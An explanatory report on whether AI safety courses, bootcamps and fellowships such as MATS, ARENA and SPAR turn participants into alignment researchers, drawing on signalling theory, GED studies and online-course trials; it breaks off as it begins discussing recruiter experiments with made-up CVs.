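# Do courses, bootcamps and fellowships produce working alignment researchers?

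## What are the training routes, and what would count as success?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy, security and the prevention of misuse. The traditional route into alignment research, as in most sciences, is a doctorate followed by a research post at a university or a company. Over roughly the past eight years, online courses, bootcamps and mentored fellowships have become a second set of routes. They last weeks or months. Most cost participants little or nothing, and the fellowships pay them.

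A doctorate usually takes three to six years. The student works under a supervisor on a narrow problem, often on a modest stipend, and finishes with a thesis, some papers, a reference from an established scientist and much practice at choosing problems and getting unstuck. The newer programmes differ mainly in which parts of this they offer.

### Four kinds of programme

The route that requires the least commitment is a cohort course, an online course with admission by application and scheduled group discussions. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, runs several on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Participants read for two or three hours, then join a two-hour discussion with about eight people and a facilitator. They do this daily for a week or weekly for five weeks, and mostly learn what the field is and who works on what. BlueDot's 30-hour "project sprint"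 for people who can code is closer to research and includes weekly mentoring.

In part-time projects, people work on a research question in their spare time. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs each participant with a mentor for three months and does not require research experience. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects. AI Safety Camp is similar, but participants form teams around projects the organisers have already picked. An events listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, shows 27 projects in the 2026 round. These include outreach and campaigning for a pause in AI development, so a good share of the camp's participants never attempt alignment research.

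Bootcamps are full-time, taught programs. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to a shared office in London for four or five weeks. They spend most days programming in pairs on exercises about how language models work internally, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and testing what models can do. They spend the last week on a small project. ML4Good's bootcamps are residential and last eight days, with one track for technical people and another for governance and strategy.

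A fellowship is a research placement of a few months under a mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in summer 2026, up from 31 fellows and seven mentors in its first full-scale cohort, which MATS's *Summer 2022* describes. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Each officially lasts ten or twelve weeks, but MATS reports that about 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months.

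Other fellowships arrange the work differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose which to pursue and shape them. LASR Labs in London puts participants in teams of three or four and builds the programme around one paper per team. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, in Berkeley, also helps fellows find a job or start an organisation. The table lists the terms offered in 2026.

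| Programme | Length | Format | Pay | Selection | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact (cohort course) | 25–40 hours | Online groups | None; free | Application | 10,000+ alumni in all |
| AI Safety Camp (part-time project) | 3 months, 10 hours a week | Online teams | — | Application to a project | 27 projects |
| SPAR (part-time project) | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote, with a mentor | None, on 2025 terms | 6,000 applications for 500+ places | 500+ in the latest round |
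| ARENA (bootcamp) | 4–5 weeks | In person, London | None; travel, housing and food covered | 571 applicants, 30–35 offers | About 30 a cohort |
| ML4Good (bootcamp) | 8 days | Residential | None; free board | Application | About 20 a camp |
| MATS (fellowship) | 10–12 weeks, often extended | Mostly in person, Berkeley or London | $5,000 a month, $6,400 from January 2027; housing | About 2,200 applicants, 120 offers | About 120 in summer |
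| Anthropic (fellowship) | 4 months | Shared offices, Berkeley or London | $3,850 a week | Application; no doctorate needed | 200+ since early 2025 |
| Constellation (Astra fellowship) | 5 months | In person, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Application; no safety experience needed | — |
| LASR Labs (fellowship) | 13 weeks | In person, London | £15,000 in total | Skills test and interview | Teams of 3–4 |

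The programmes with known applicant numbers accept few of their applicants. MATS made offers to about one applicant in 18. ARENA's rate for its May 2026 cohort was similar. ARENA reports both 30 and 35 offers, but 35 fits better, since eight people could not come and 27 started. SPAR, though part-time and unpaid, expected to take roughly one application in twelve. These ratios are only a rough guide to how good the entrants are, because a programme's acceptance rate can fall without it admitting anyone better. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, saw applications rise from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months and thinks that many of the additional ones were weaker.

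Some people do both a doctorate and one or more of these programmes. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's May 2026 cohort, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship. ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want a fellowship or a job next. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, lists someone with a doctorate in alignment who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS.

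*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships in research, policy or journalism, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The true overlap is probably larger, because the sample covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

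Adding up placements across programmes can count the same person more than once. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS, and then gets a research job can appear as a success in all three programmes' alumni statistics.

### What would count as success

Completion is the lowest standard of success. It is a useful measure for an online course that anyone can drop without consequence, but almost everyone finishes a selective residential programme. For example, 26 of the 27 people who started ARENA's May cohort completed it. ARENA instead judges itself on whether it found strong participants, taught them machine learning, introduced them to people in the field and sped up their move into AI safety. A bootcamp could do well on the first three without producing any researchers.

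Programmes most often cite jobs in AI safety as their standard of success. They usually report a placement rate, which is the share of some stated group of participants who got a relevant job, but they define "relevant" differently. BlueDot Impact speaks of "impactful roles". MATS counts alumni who work in "AI safety/security", and its tracks now include biosecurity, policy, and founding new organisations. In a recent review of its programmes, Kairos counted only full-time roles at what it considers "core" AI safety organisations, which meant checking each person by hand. Somebody who writes policy briefs at a safety institute could meet all of these definitions without being a working alignment researcher, which here means a person who is paid to do alignment research or who produces it regularly. Most published placement rates therefore measure entry into a broader field than alignment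 research.

Published research is a better measure of success, but the timing matters. LASR Labs organises its thirteen weeks so that every team submits a paper, and Anthropic aims for its fellows to produce public work. A paper written during such a programme is evidence that the participant could carry out a project with a supervisor, colleagues, computing power and a deadline. A paper written a year after the programme, without that support, is much better evidence of lasting ability.

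Independent research is a still harder standard, because the person has to choose the question as well as answer it. This requires research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth doing. LASR Labs spends its first week comparing possible projects and acknowledges that learning to do this well often takes many years. MATS tests applicants to its empirical track for research taste, so it looks for some of this skill before training begins. Someone can write a first-author paper on a mentor's idea without being tested on this at all, and I know of no simple measure that would test it, because it may take years to see whether a problem was well chosen.

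Some alumni start organisations. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and the three later co-founded the AI Futures Project, according to their testimonial for Constellation. A founder may do little research but create jobs for several people who do. Founders are rare, so if one cohort produces two and the next produces none, the difference may be only luck.

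All of these standards concern participants. AI Safety Camp commissioned Holton and Yagudin to assess its impact, and they started instead from how the camp might raise the productivity of the whole field. This approach includes benefits that placement rates don't measure. SPAR, for example, points out that its mentors get more work done and learn to manage researchers.

### What a placement adds

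Suppose an engineer called Ana applies to a twelve-week fellowship. She has taught herself machine learning and published one small paper. She gets in, and eighteen months later a laboratory is paying her to do alignment research. The fellowship correctly counts her among its successes, but whether it caused her success depends on what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

Put invented numbers on it. Among all engineers who would like to do alignment research, say 10% get such a job within eighteen months without a fellowship. Ana is stronger than most of them, and her chance without the fellowship would have been 60%. With it, her chance was 80%. The gap between Ana and the ordinary hopeful is then 70 percentage points, and it has two parts:

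80 − 10 = (60 − 10) + (80 − 60)

The first part, 50 points, is the selection effect: the part of alumni success that comes from whom the programme admitted. The other 20 points are the treatment effect, the part the programme caused. An alumni survey would show only a figure near 80%. A fellowship with no effect could report the same 80% if it admitted people a little better than Ana.

Nobody can observe Ana's 60%, because she attended. An evaluator has to estimate it from similar people who did not. Rejected applicants are the natural comparison group, but an imperfect one, because some of them are admitted later. MATS routinely admits people who have applied several times before.

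ARENA's May 2026 cohort illustrates the selection effect. Six participants had full-time positions in AI safety to go to when the bootcamp ended, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before it began. The bootcamp therefore cannot have got them the offers, though it may well have made them better at the jobs.

Even a large treatment effect on Ana does not guarantee that the field has gained a researcher. For her placement to add one, two conditions must hold:

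1. Ana would not have got there otherwise.
2. The job would not otherwise have gone to someone as good.

The second condition fails through displacement, which happens when a graduate takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. The fellowship then changes who does the work but not how much gets done. The runner-up may find another research post, in which case the same question applies to that post. If the laboratory would have left Ana's job unfilled, her whole contribution is a gain. If it would have hired someone weaker, the gain is the difference between their contributions.

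If the treatment effect is still 20 points, and half of the jobs people get because of the fellowship would otherwise have stayed empty while equal candidates would have taken the other half, the fellowship adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of a researcher for each person like Ana whom it admits, or one for every ten. Its placement rate is still 80%. The real values could be far better or worse. A survey of alumni is a poor way to learn what share of the jobs would have stayed empty, because employers are the ones who know about the runner-up.

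Helping someone become an alignment researcher sooner is a separate benefit. If Ana becomes one in a year with a fellowship but would have taken three years without it, the fellowship adds no researcher in the long run. It adds up to two years of her work, provided that nobody equally good would have held the post in the meantime. An evaluator would correctly find a large effect after eighteen months and none after four years, so any comparison of outcomes needs to include the date of measurement.

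How much those two years matter depends on how soon one expects powerful AI. Kairos used to worry that, if it came quickly, early-career people would take too long to become useful. At the time, it estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years, and it now estimates five to nine months. If powerful AI is close enough, speed is the main benefit a training programme can offer, and getting a researcher started two years earlier could matter more than adding one who arrives in 2032.

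## Why might a short programme help someone get hired?

Suppose the fellowship raised Ana's chance of a research job from 60% to 80%. She may have become a better researcher. Or she may have learned little, and a laboratory hired her because it trusted how the fellowship chose its fellows, or because her mentor recommended her. Economists have debated the same possibilities since the 1960s, mostly to explain why people with more schooling earn more, and they have found ways to distinguish some of the explanations.

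### Four accounts

Gary Becker gave the first account its standard form in his 1964 book *Human Capital*. Human capital is the skill and knowledge that make a person more productive. Someone who trains gives up time and money now, produces more later, and gets higher pay because of it. If this account is complete, the benefit should depend only on what the person learns. A longer or better course should help more than a short or bad one, and someone who got the certificate without learning anything should gain nothing.

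Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is and may not find out for some time after hiring. Applicants can improve their odds by doing something that able people find easier than others do. A credential earned this way is a signal to employers of ability the person already had. Someone who learned nothing while earning it would still benefit from holding it, and an equally able person without it would be at a disadvantage.

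Kenneth Arrow, in *Higher Education as a Filter* (1973), and Joseph Stiglitz, in a 1975 paper on screening, put more weight on the institution. A college examines people and turns some away, which saves employers from having to test them. Under signalling, the applicant decides whether a credential is worth earning, but under screening the institution decides who may have it. The credential's value therefore depends on how accurately the institution judges people. Arrow's college filters people twice, at admission and at graduation, so being admitted might be enough to help someone get hired.

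Lastly, a short programme might help by providing contacts and references. A contact may tell someone about a vacancy, or may vouch for them to an employer who knows nothing about them. James Albrecht proposed a test of the second possibility in 1981, which Altonji and Pierret (2001) mention in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*. If a referral from a current worker carries some of the same information as a diploma, schooling should matter less for applicants who have one.

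All four can be true of the same person at once, which is why it is hard to measure any of them.

### Spence's example

In a simple model of hiring, one kind of worker produces 1 and another produces 2, and no employer can tell them apart at the interview. Anyone can obtain a credential at whatever level y they choose, though they learn nothing from it. The money, time and unpleasantness involved in reaching level y add up to y for the less productive workers and y/2 for the more productive ones.

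Employers believe that anyone whose credential is at or above some level y\* produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and they pay accordingly. Nobody then has a reason to choose any level except zero or y\*, because a level in between costs more than zero for the same pay, and a level above y\* costs more than y\* for the same pay.

The less productive workers stay at zero if the higher wage minus the cost leaves them worse off than the lower wage:

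2 − y\* < 1, so y\* > 1

The more productive workers obtain the credential if it leaves them better off:

2 − y\*/2 > 1, so y\* < 2

Both conditions hold when y\* lies between 1 and 2. At y\* = 1.5, for instance, the choices look like this:

| Worker | Produces | Cost of the credential | Pay minus cost, with it | Pay without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| More productive | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

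Only the more productive workers get the credential. Employers later find that everyone with it produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, which confirms their belief that workers with the credential are more productive. An outsider who looked at the wages would conclude that the credential doubles a worker's output.

The arrangement can leave everybody worse off. If half the workers are of each kind and there is no credential, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the credential at 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 1.25 after the cost of earning it. If only a fifth of workers were of the more productive kind, the average wage would be 1.2, and those workers would gain slightly from the credential. Some sorting may be worthwhile if it puts people in jobs that suit them. But raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 increases the cost to the more productive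 workers from 0.55 to 0.95 without sorting people any better.

If the credential cost both kinds of worker the same, either both would find it worth having or neither would, so employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. Spence also shows that a credential requirement can persist even when it doesn't separate the two kinds. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and employers pay 1.5 to people with a credential of level 0.4 and 1 to people without it. Both kinds will get the credential, since even the less productive are left with 1.1 after its cost. Employers learn nothing from it, but any worker who went without it would be worse off.

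Real credentials usually teach something, and Spence's model allows for that. Spence adds that if a credential teaches a great deal relative to its cost, everyone will want it, and it may stop distinguishing one applicant from another.

### What does a free course cost?

BlueDot's courses are free, so participants give up only their time. Quick readers finish the reading sooner, but a two-hour discussion takes everyone two hours, so the sacrifice varies little with research ability. It varies much more with interest, because someone who would have read the material anyway gives up almost nothing. Finishing such a course is therefore decent evidence that a person cares about the subject but weak evidence that they can do research. Spence anticipated that the same credential could work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because one kind of ability may make it easier to earn while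 another makes no difference.

A paid fellowship doesn't fit Spence's model, which needs the signal to cost able people less. Anthropic pays its fellows well, so many people gain money by attending. The main cost is the salary they could have earned elsewhere, which is often highest for the most able. An engineer who takes a pay cut to join a fellowship shows commitment, but a weaker engineer could make the same gesture while giving up less money.

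When a fellowship rejects most applicants, the time spent getting in is what separates strong applicants from weak ones. Suppose each application takes 20 hours, a strong applicant has a one-in-two chance and a weak one a one-in-fifty chance, and both keep applying until they succeed. If each attempt is independent, the strong applicant can expect to spend 40 hours and the weak one 1,000. In general, if an application takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, the expected time spent applying is t/p. The weak applicant's expected time is 25 times the strong one's, whereas the cost of education differed by a factor of two between Spence's two kinds of worker. The gap is larger still if the programme counts past rejections against applicants.

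A strong applicant can expect to get in after fewer applications than a weak one only because the selectors can tell them apart. If the selectors chose at random, both would expect to apply equally often, and employers would learn nothing about ability from admission, however low the acceptance rate.

If a programme selects applicants competently, admission can be a much stronger signal than completion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would make good researchers, and the programme admits 40 of them and 18 of the other 900, an acceptance rate of about 6%. An employer who picked an applicant at random would have a 10% chance of finding a good researcher, while one who picked from those admitted would have a 69% chance. If 39 of the 40 good researchers and 17 of the other 18 finish, picking from those who finish raises the chance only to 70%, because almost everyone finishes. These numbers are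 invented, but the completion rate is close to ARENA's.

An employer can learn more from things that vary among finishers, such as the quality of a fellow's paper or a mentor's enthusiasm, than from the fact that someone finished. A place on the MATS extension, which most fellows take up, is probably also slightly more informative than having finished the first ten or twelve weeks.

### Tests on school certificates

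To measure a credential's value as a signal, a researcher needs to compare equally skilled people, only some of whom hold it. In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) found such people among Americans who had left high school without a diploma. These dropouts could earn an alternative certificate, the GED, by passing five tests that took nearly eight hours in total. The fee ranged from nothing to about $50, so for most people the main burden was the preparation and the unpleasantness of another exam.

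In 1990 states had different pass marks for the GED, so a young person in Texas could hold one while someone in New York with the same scores did not. Tyler and his colleagues studied people who took the tests that year at ages 16 to 21, and obtained average earnings for 1995 from social security records.

They also compared higher scorers, who held a GED in both sets of states, because wages differ between states for other reasons. In their first comparison, low-scoring white dropouts with the certificate earned $9,628 a year, while those with similar scores but no certificate, in New York and Florida, earned $7,849, a gap of $1,779. Among higher scorers, the gap between the same sets of states was $305. Subtracting the second gap from the first, and allowing for rounding, leaves $1,473, or about 19% of what the uncertified group earned.

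A second comparison, with Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Nebraska as the states with the low pass mark, gave an estimate of $1,531. A third gave $907, which is probably too low because some people counted as having no GED had retaken the tests and passed.

These effects are large for a certificate, but the estimates are imprecise. The first is based on 653 people with the certificate in the score range that mattered, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $140 to $2,800. It could also be too high if some able people in the easier states did just enough work to pass. When Tyler and colleagues made a harsh allowance for this, the first estimate fell from $1,473 to $612, although the other two fell only a little.

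The timing is also odd, because one might expect a signal to help most at the start. In the first comparison, GED holders earned less than the others for two years and earned more later. Perhaps the certificate got people into jobs that trained them, and the calculation includes the later pay rises in the signal's value.

For minority dropouts, the same comparisons showed no statistically significant gain. One suggested explanation is that employers may discount a certificate when people often obtain it for reasons other than their own initiative. In Florida, about 17% of young minority men who earned a GED in 1995 did so in prison, against 4% of young white men. By a rough estimate, two government training programmes accounted for 37% of the GEDs earned by minority dropouts in 1990 and 12% of those earned by white dropouts. The data were not enough to establish whether employers' discounting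 explained the result.

Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, studied ordinary diplomas, which students in some states receive only if they pass an exit exam. They compared people who barely passed with people who barely failed. Two students just either side of the pass mark are about equally able, so if the one with a diploma earns more, the diploma itself must be the reason. This near-miss comparison suits signalling theory particularly well because an employer who sees only the diploma should pay its weakest holder as much as the average holder. The whole value of the signal should therefore appear as a jump in earnings at the pass mark.

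They found little sign of a jump in earnings. The comparison centred on students who had failed the exam at least once and were retaking it at the end of their final year. *School qualifications* (Clark, 2010) charts these students' total earnings over the six years after high school. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010), an earlier version of the study, used records from Florida and Texas. They could rule out a premium of 8% in each state, and anything above 5% or 6% when they combined the two. A premium of 3% would be worth having and would fit their data, but most of the much larger raw pay gap between people with and without diplomas must come from something else.

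### Why the results differ

The two studies may disagree partly by chance. The interval around the first GED estimate runs from about 2% to 36% of earnings, so a small true effect would fit both.

A certificate is also worth more when employers know little else about the person. Someone who narrowly fails a high school exit exam, and so misses the diploma, can still say they attended school through twelfth grade. A dropout has less to show, so the GED may be the best evidence available.

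The pass mark matters too. *Modeling the signaling value of the GED* (Lofstrom and Tyler, 2008) compares people who earned the certificate before Texas raised its pass mark in 1997 with people who had the same scores but failed under the new standard. It finds no gain in earnings from holding the certificate. Lofstrom and Tyler suspect that Texas had set its standard so low for so long that employers had stopped taking the certificate seriously. That can't be the whole explanation, because Texas supplied about half of the test-takers in the low-pass-mark states behind the $1,531 estimate.

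*The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010), a review of the wider literature, concluded that the certificate has minimal value in the labour market. That is an average over all holders, while Tyler and his colleagues studied only people near the pass mark, for whom the certificate may matter most. The evidence supports a signalling effect that is small for most people and possibly larger for those with little else on their record.

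### How quickly employers find out

A credential is useful to an employer until the employer has better evidence of a person's ability. Altonji and Pierret tested whether employers rely on schooling at first and then on what they see at work. They used a survey that had followed young American men since 1979, when the men were in their teens or early twenties. The survey included scores on a military aptitude test, which the researchers could see and employers mostly could not.

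If employers learn, schooling should count for less in a man's wage as his career goes on, and the hidden test score should count for more. In the model, the weights after t years of work are:

weight on schooling = starting weight − θₜ × a

weight on test score = starting weight + θₜ × b

Here a and b are positive numbers, and θₜ, which rises from 0 towards 1, is the share of the employer's initial ignorance that has gone by year t. If an extra year of schooling goes with a test score 0.2 units higher, the model implies that a should be 0.2 times b, because the weight on schooling falls only by the part that stood in for the test score.

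In Altonji and Pierret's estimates, a year of schooling went with roughly 6% to 8% higher pay for a man with no work experience. As experience grew, the weight on schooling fell and the weight on the test score rose. The same happened when they used a father's education or a sibling's wage in place of the test score as the hidden clue to ability. Training at work could explain the rising weight on the test score, but educated workers usually get more training, so the weight on schooling should have risen too.

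This means that employers use schooling partly as a stand-in for ability they can't yet see, though school may also teach something. Altonji and Pierret write, "The faster firms learn, the less relevant signaling is."

They studied the wages of people in work but not who gets hired. An employer learns nothing about an applicant it turns away. Spence similarly argued that a firm that never hires people without a given credential never sees the evidence that would prove its beliefs about them wrong. A credential could therefore determine whether someone has a career at all, even if it stops affecting pay within a few years.

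### What each account predicts for alignment training

Applied to fellowships and bootcamps, the accounts disagree most clearly about cases that alumni surveys rarely separate.

| Account | Admitted but did not attend | Attended but left it off the CV | After some years in the job | If intake doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | No benefit | Full benefit | Lasts while the skill is useful | Same benefit each, if teaching stays as good |
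| Signalling | None, if the costly part is the work itself | No benefit | Fades as the employer learns | Falls if the programme becomes easier for weak applicants |
| Screening | Benefit, if employers hear of the offer | No benefit | Fades as the employer learns | Falls if the standard of entry drops |
| Contacts and references | Little benefit | Most of the benefit | The first job may lead to others | Falls if each mentor has more people to recommend |

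If people like the eight who could not take up their ARENA offers later do as well as those who attended, ARENA's teaching adds little to their careers. Eight is far too few to judge by, but several years of such cases across several programmes would start to provide evidence, as long as people missed the programme because of something like a visa refusal and not a better job.

If short programmes help people get hired by making them more skilled, as the human capital account holds, the amount of practice should matter a great deal. An eight-day bootcamp could teach a newcomer enough to decide what to do next, but it could hardly turn anyone into a researcher. Three months with a mentor, followed by a six-to-twelve-month extension, plausibly could. Participants should also improve on skill tests whose results employers never see.

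If a programme's name is what helps people get hired, it should mainly help those who lack other evidence of ability. Many of ARENA's participants have or are pursuing doctorates, and a bootcamp adds little to a CV that already has one, whereas an engineer with no publications has much more to gain. But the engineer may also have more to learn, so a larger benefit for engineers would not by itself show that the name was responsible. A better test would be to give employers the same applications with and without the programme's name, much as researchers have done with certificates from online courses.

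Employers in this field can often judge applicants on more than the programme's name. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) adapts Spence's model to firms that have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, and a laboratory that can read a candidate's code and papers is in that position. The more weight such employers put on the work itself, the less the name should matter once an applicant has reached the interview, though it may still affect who gets an interview.

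The contacts account leads to the most specific predictions. If it is right, fellows should end up disproportionately at the organisations where their mentors work, and between two equally good fellows in the same cohort, the one with the better-connected mentor should have better prospects. An in-person programme in Berkeley should also help more than a remote one that teaches the same things.

A mentored fellowship makes these mechanisms unusually hard to separate, because the mentor teaches the fellow, watches the work for months, and then writes the reference. Anthropic's own staff mentor each fellow for four months, so Anthropic learns what an ordinary employer learns only after hiring. For Anthropic, the fellowship is therefore close to a long job trial. Its decision whether to hire a fellow is also a signal to other laboratories.

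The mechanism also affects how many researchers the field gains. Teaching can increase the total amount of good research even if every job would have been filled anyway. A signal or a reference does so only by putting better people in the jobs, or by persuading an employer to fill a post it would have left empty. Tyler and colleagues similarly note that if the GED certificate only moves earnings from dropouts without it to dropouts with it, society gains nothing and loses the cost of the tests.

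## Do people finish open online courses, and do certificates help them find work?

Few of the people who sign up for an open online course earn a certificate, so few have one to show employers. These courses, also called MOOCs (massive open online courses), are open to anyone and usually free, and they teach mostly through recorded lectures and computer-marked exercises. They have little in common with a mentored fellowship, but researchers have studied them with far more people than any alignment programme could supply, in several cases using random assignment.

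### Who finishes

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every open course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to May 2018. The 261 courses, many offered more than once, drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. In the average course, 52% of registrants never opened the material. In 2017–18, the last year of the data, between 2% and 46% reached the pass mark, depending on who is counted.

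| Group counted, 2017–18 | Size | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | 1,717,333 | 30,650 | 1.8% |
| Those who opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| Those who said in a survey that they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |

The 1.8% completion rate makes open courses look worse than they are, because registering is free and takes a minute, so many of the people counted only wanted a look. The 46% rate among people who paid is too high to apply to everyone. Paying may motivate people to finish, but those who pay are also more determined to begin with, so charging everyone would not raise completion to 46%. Even the 15.4% rate is probably a little too high, because it leaves out everyone who skipped the survey.

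Which figure to use depends on the decision. A funder who wants to know how many trained people a thousand sign-ups will produce needs the first row, while the last row is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a certificate. Comparing one programme's first row with another's last is a mistake. Almost everyone who started ARENA's May 2026 bootcamp finished it, but under 5% of applicants did. Neither that figure nor Harvard's 1.8% is a sensible way to judge the teaching.

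Completion rates did not improve between 2013–14 and 2017–18. Among people who opened a course, the rate rose from 5.0% to 5.9% in the second year and then fell to 3.1%. Among those who paid, it rose from 44% to a peak of 56% and then fell to 46%. The overall decline came almost entirely from people who did not pay, about 4.7% of whom finished in 2013–14 and about 1.0% in 2017–18. In 2013–14, edX issued about as many certificates as there were finishers, though few had paid. By 2017–18, it issued about as many as there were paying finishers. Many people had probably been finishing to get the certificate and stopped when it was no longer free, although the kind of person who signs up may also have changed.

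Most learners did not come back, either. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another Harvard or MIT course the following year, compared with 10% of those who started in 2016–17.

Some people who ran these courses think completion is the wrong test. Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor who studied the edX data, told The Hechinger Report that a better one might be whether students complete more than they expected to. On average across the courses, about a quarter of learners opened at least half of the chapters, but only 5% earned a certificate. An engineer who wants to understand one technique has no reason to take the final exam. But someone who leaves halfway has no certificate to show an employer, so any benefit has to come from what they learned.

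### Can a nudge help?

If people drop out because they fail to plan or lose motivation, a short exercise at the start might keep them going. Early trials were encouraging. In one trial of 60,000 students, a planning exercise raised completion by as much as 29% among committed students who were fluent in English.

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested five exercises meant to help students finish online courses. Over two and a half years, they randomly assigned about 269,000 students in 247 courses at Harvard, MIT and Stanford to do an exercise or none in a survey before the course. Some exercises had students plan ahead or name a person who would hold them to account. Another asked them to write about how finishing the course would serve their values. None of the five significantly raised overall completion. The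 planning exercises made students more active, but only for the first few weeks.

The exercise about values did raise completion among students in less-developed countries, by almost 3% according to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020). It worked only in courses where those students had been finishing much less often than students in richer countries, and it backfired in some other courses. Using machine learning to choose an exercise for each student did no better than choosing at random. The researchers concluded that the average effect of such exercises can shrink tenfold when they are used in many courses instead of a handful. Alignment programmes often judge a new format on one or two cohorts, so they should expect some of their early successes to shrink too.

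### Does free access lead to a job?

Two trials in Latin America followed people from the offer of a course through to employment. In Costa Rica, researchers randomly selected some of 8,543 workers who had applied for training and gave them free access to Coursera, a commercial online course platform. Private firms had helped choose the courses. IPA's *Evaluating the Impact of Public Online Job Training Courses for COVID-19-Affected Workers* reports that 42% of those given access enrolled in a course and 10% completed one. Some of them also got a phone call every two weeks from staff who offered help and encouragement, but the calls had no effect beyond that of a standard weekly email.

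The trial found no significant effect on labour-market outcomes about two years later, according to its abstract in the AEA RCT Registry (2024), a public register of economic experiments. Enrolment in post-secondary education was 11% higher among people offered the courses, but the difference was only marginally significant. This group was also more likely to have worked in a related field during the previous year.

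The trial could easily have missed a large benefit to the few who finished, so it doesn't show that finishing a course is useless. Suppose finishing raised a person's chance of having a job by 10 percentage points, and people who didn't finish gained nothing. With one in ten finishing, the offer would raise employment by only 1 point on average. If half of the 8,543 workers had jobs anyway, two equal groups of them would typically differ by about that much by chance. The trial is much better evidence that offering free courses to a broad group, without anything to keep people going, does little for employment.

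In the Colombian trial, the estimated effect on employment depended on the method used. *Massive Open Online Courses and Labor Market Outcomes* reports on about 21,000 applicants, of whom some 13,000 won free certificates by lottery. Half of the winners enrolled in a course and 7% completed one. Over the following year, winners were slightly more likely than losers to hold a formal job, but the difference was statistically insignificant. The researchers also looked at how employment changed around the time people completed a course, and found that formal employment rose by 10%. The second result is weaker evidence, because starting a serious job search may lead someone both to finish a course and to find a job.

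### An experiment on showing the certificate

Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, avoided the problem of low completion by studying more than 800,000 people who had already earned a Coursera certificate. They randomly chose half to receive a reminder to put it on LinkedIn and an easier way to do so. For 36,946 people in the full sample, they could match the certificate to a LinkedIn profile and see whether the person reported a new job over the next eight to twelve months.

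About 85% of this smaller group lived in developing countries. The abstract describes the participants as lacking college degrees, but just over half of the people whose careers the study followed had reported a bachelor's degree or higher.

The reminder raised the share of people who displayed the certificate by 2.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 17%. In the group without a reminder, 17.3% reported a new job. The share was 1.0 point higher in the group with one (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.9 points), a relative increase of about 6%. For jobs in technology or management, which were closer to what the courses taught, the share rose by 1.2 points from a base of 12.7%, a relative increase of 9%.

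Both groups had finished their courses before the random draw, so on average they had learned the same things and were equally able and motivated. The reminder changed only whether other people could see the certificate. The difference in new jobs therefore measures the value of showing a certificate, separately from the value of what the course taught. A comparison of finishers with dropouts cannot separate the two. The difference in new jobs does not measure how much anyone learned.

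A reminder about LinkedIn might also have led people to update their profiles with jobs they already had. To check, Athey and Palikot counted only jobs that began at least four months after the draw. The gain was then 7% for all jobs, which was not statistically significant, and 11% for the more relevant jobs, which was. Profiles in the two groups were also nearly the same length, at 1,362 and 1,356 characters, excluding certificates and new jobs. These checks make it unlikely that profile updates explain the gain, though the reminder might still have taught people to keep their profiles current and so report later jobs sooner.

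The size of the benefit to an individual is much less certain. If the whole 1.0 percentage point gain came from the 2.8% of people who displayed a certificate because of the reminder, each of them became about 36 points more likely to report a new job. A more careful calculation in the full text gives 24 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the abstract gives 11. Even 11 points is a large effect for one line on a profile, given that only 17% of people were finding new jobs. Perhaps the people who respond to a reminder are those who benefit most from displaying a certificate.

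Athey and Palikot also divided the sample into three groups by each person's chance of a new job, as predicted from their background. The gain was 1.3 points among those with the worst prospects, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 among those with the best. Only the first is statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the GED studies, in which a certificate seemed to do most for people with little else on their record. But the strongest group's true gain could have been as high as 2 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that strong candidates gain less. They found better support by having CVs scored out of 100 with and without the credential. The credential added 15 to 20 points to weak CVs and almost nothing to strong ones.

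Most certificates got very little attention. Only 30% of those in the smaller group had any views through LinkedIn from someone other than their owner.

### How recruiters read online credentials

Researchers also use made-up CVs to study the same question from the employer's side. They control everything on the page, so a difference in response must come from the credential.

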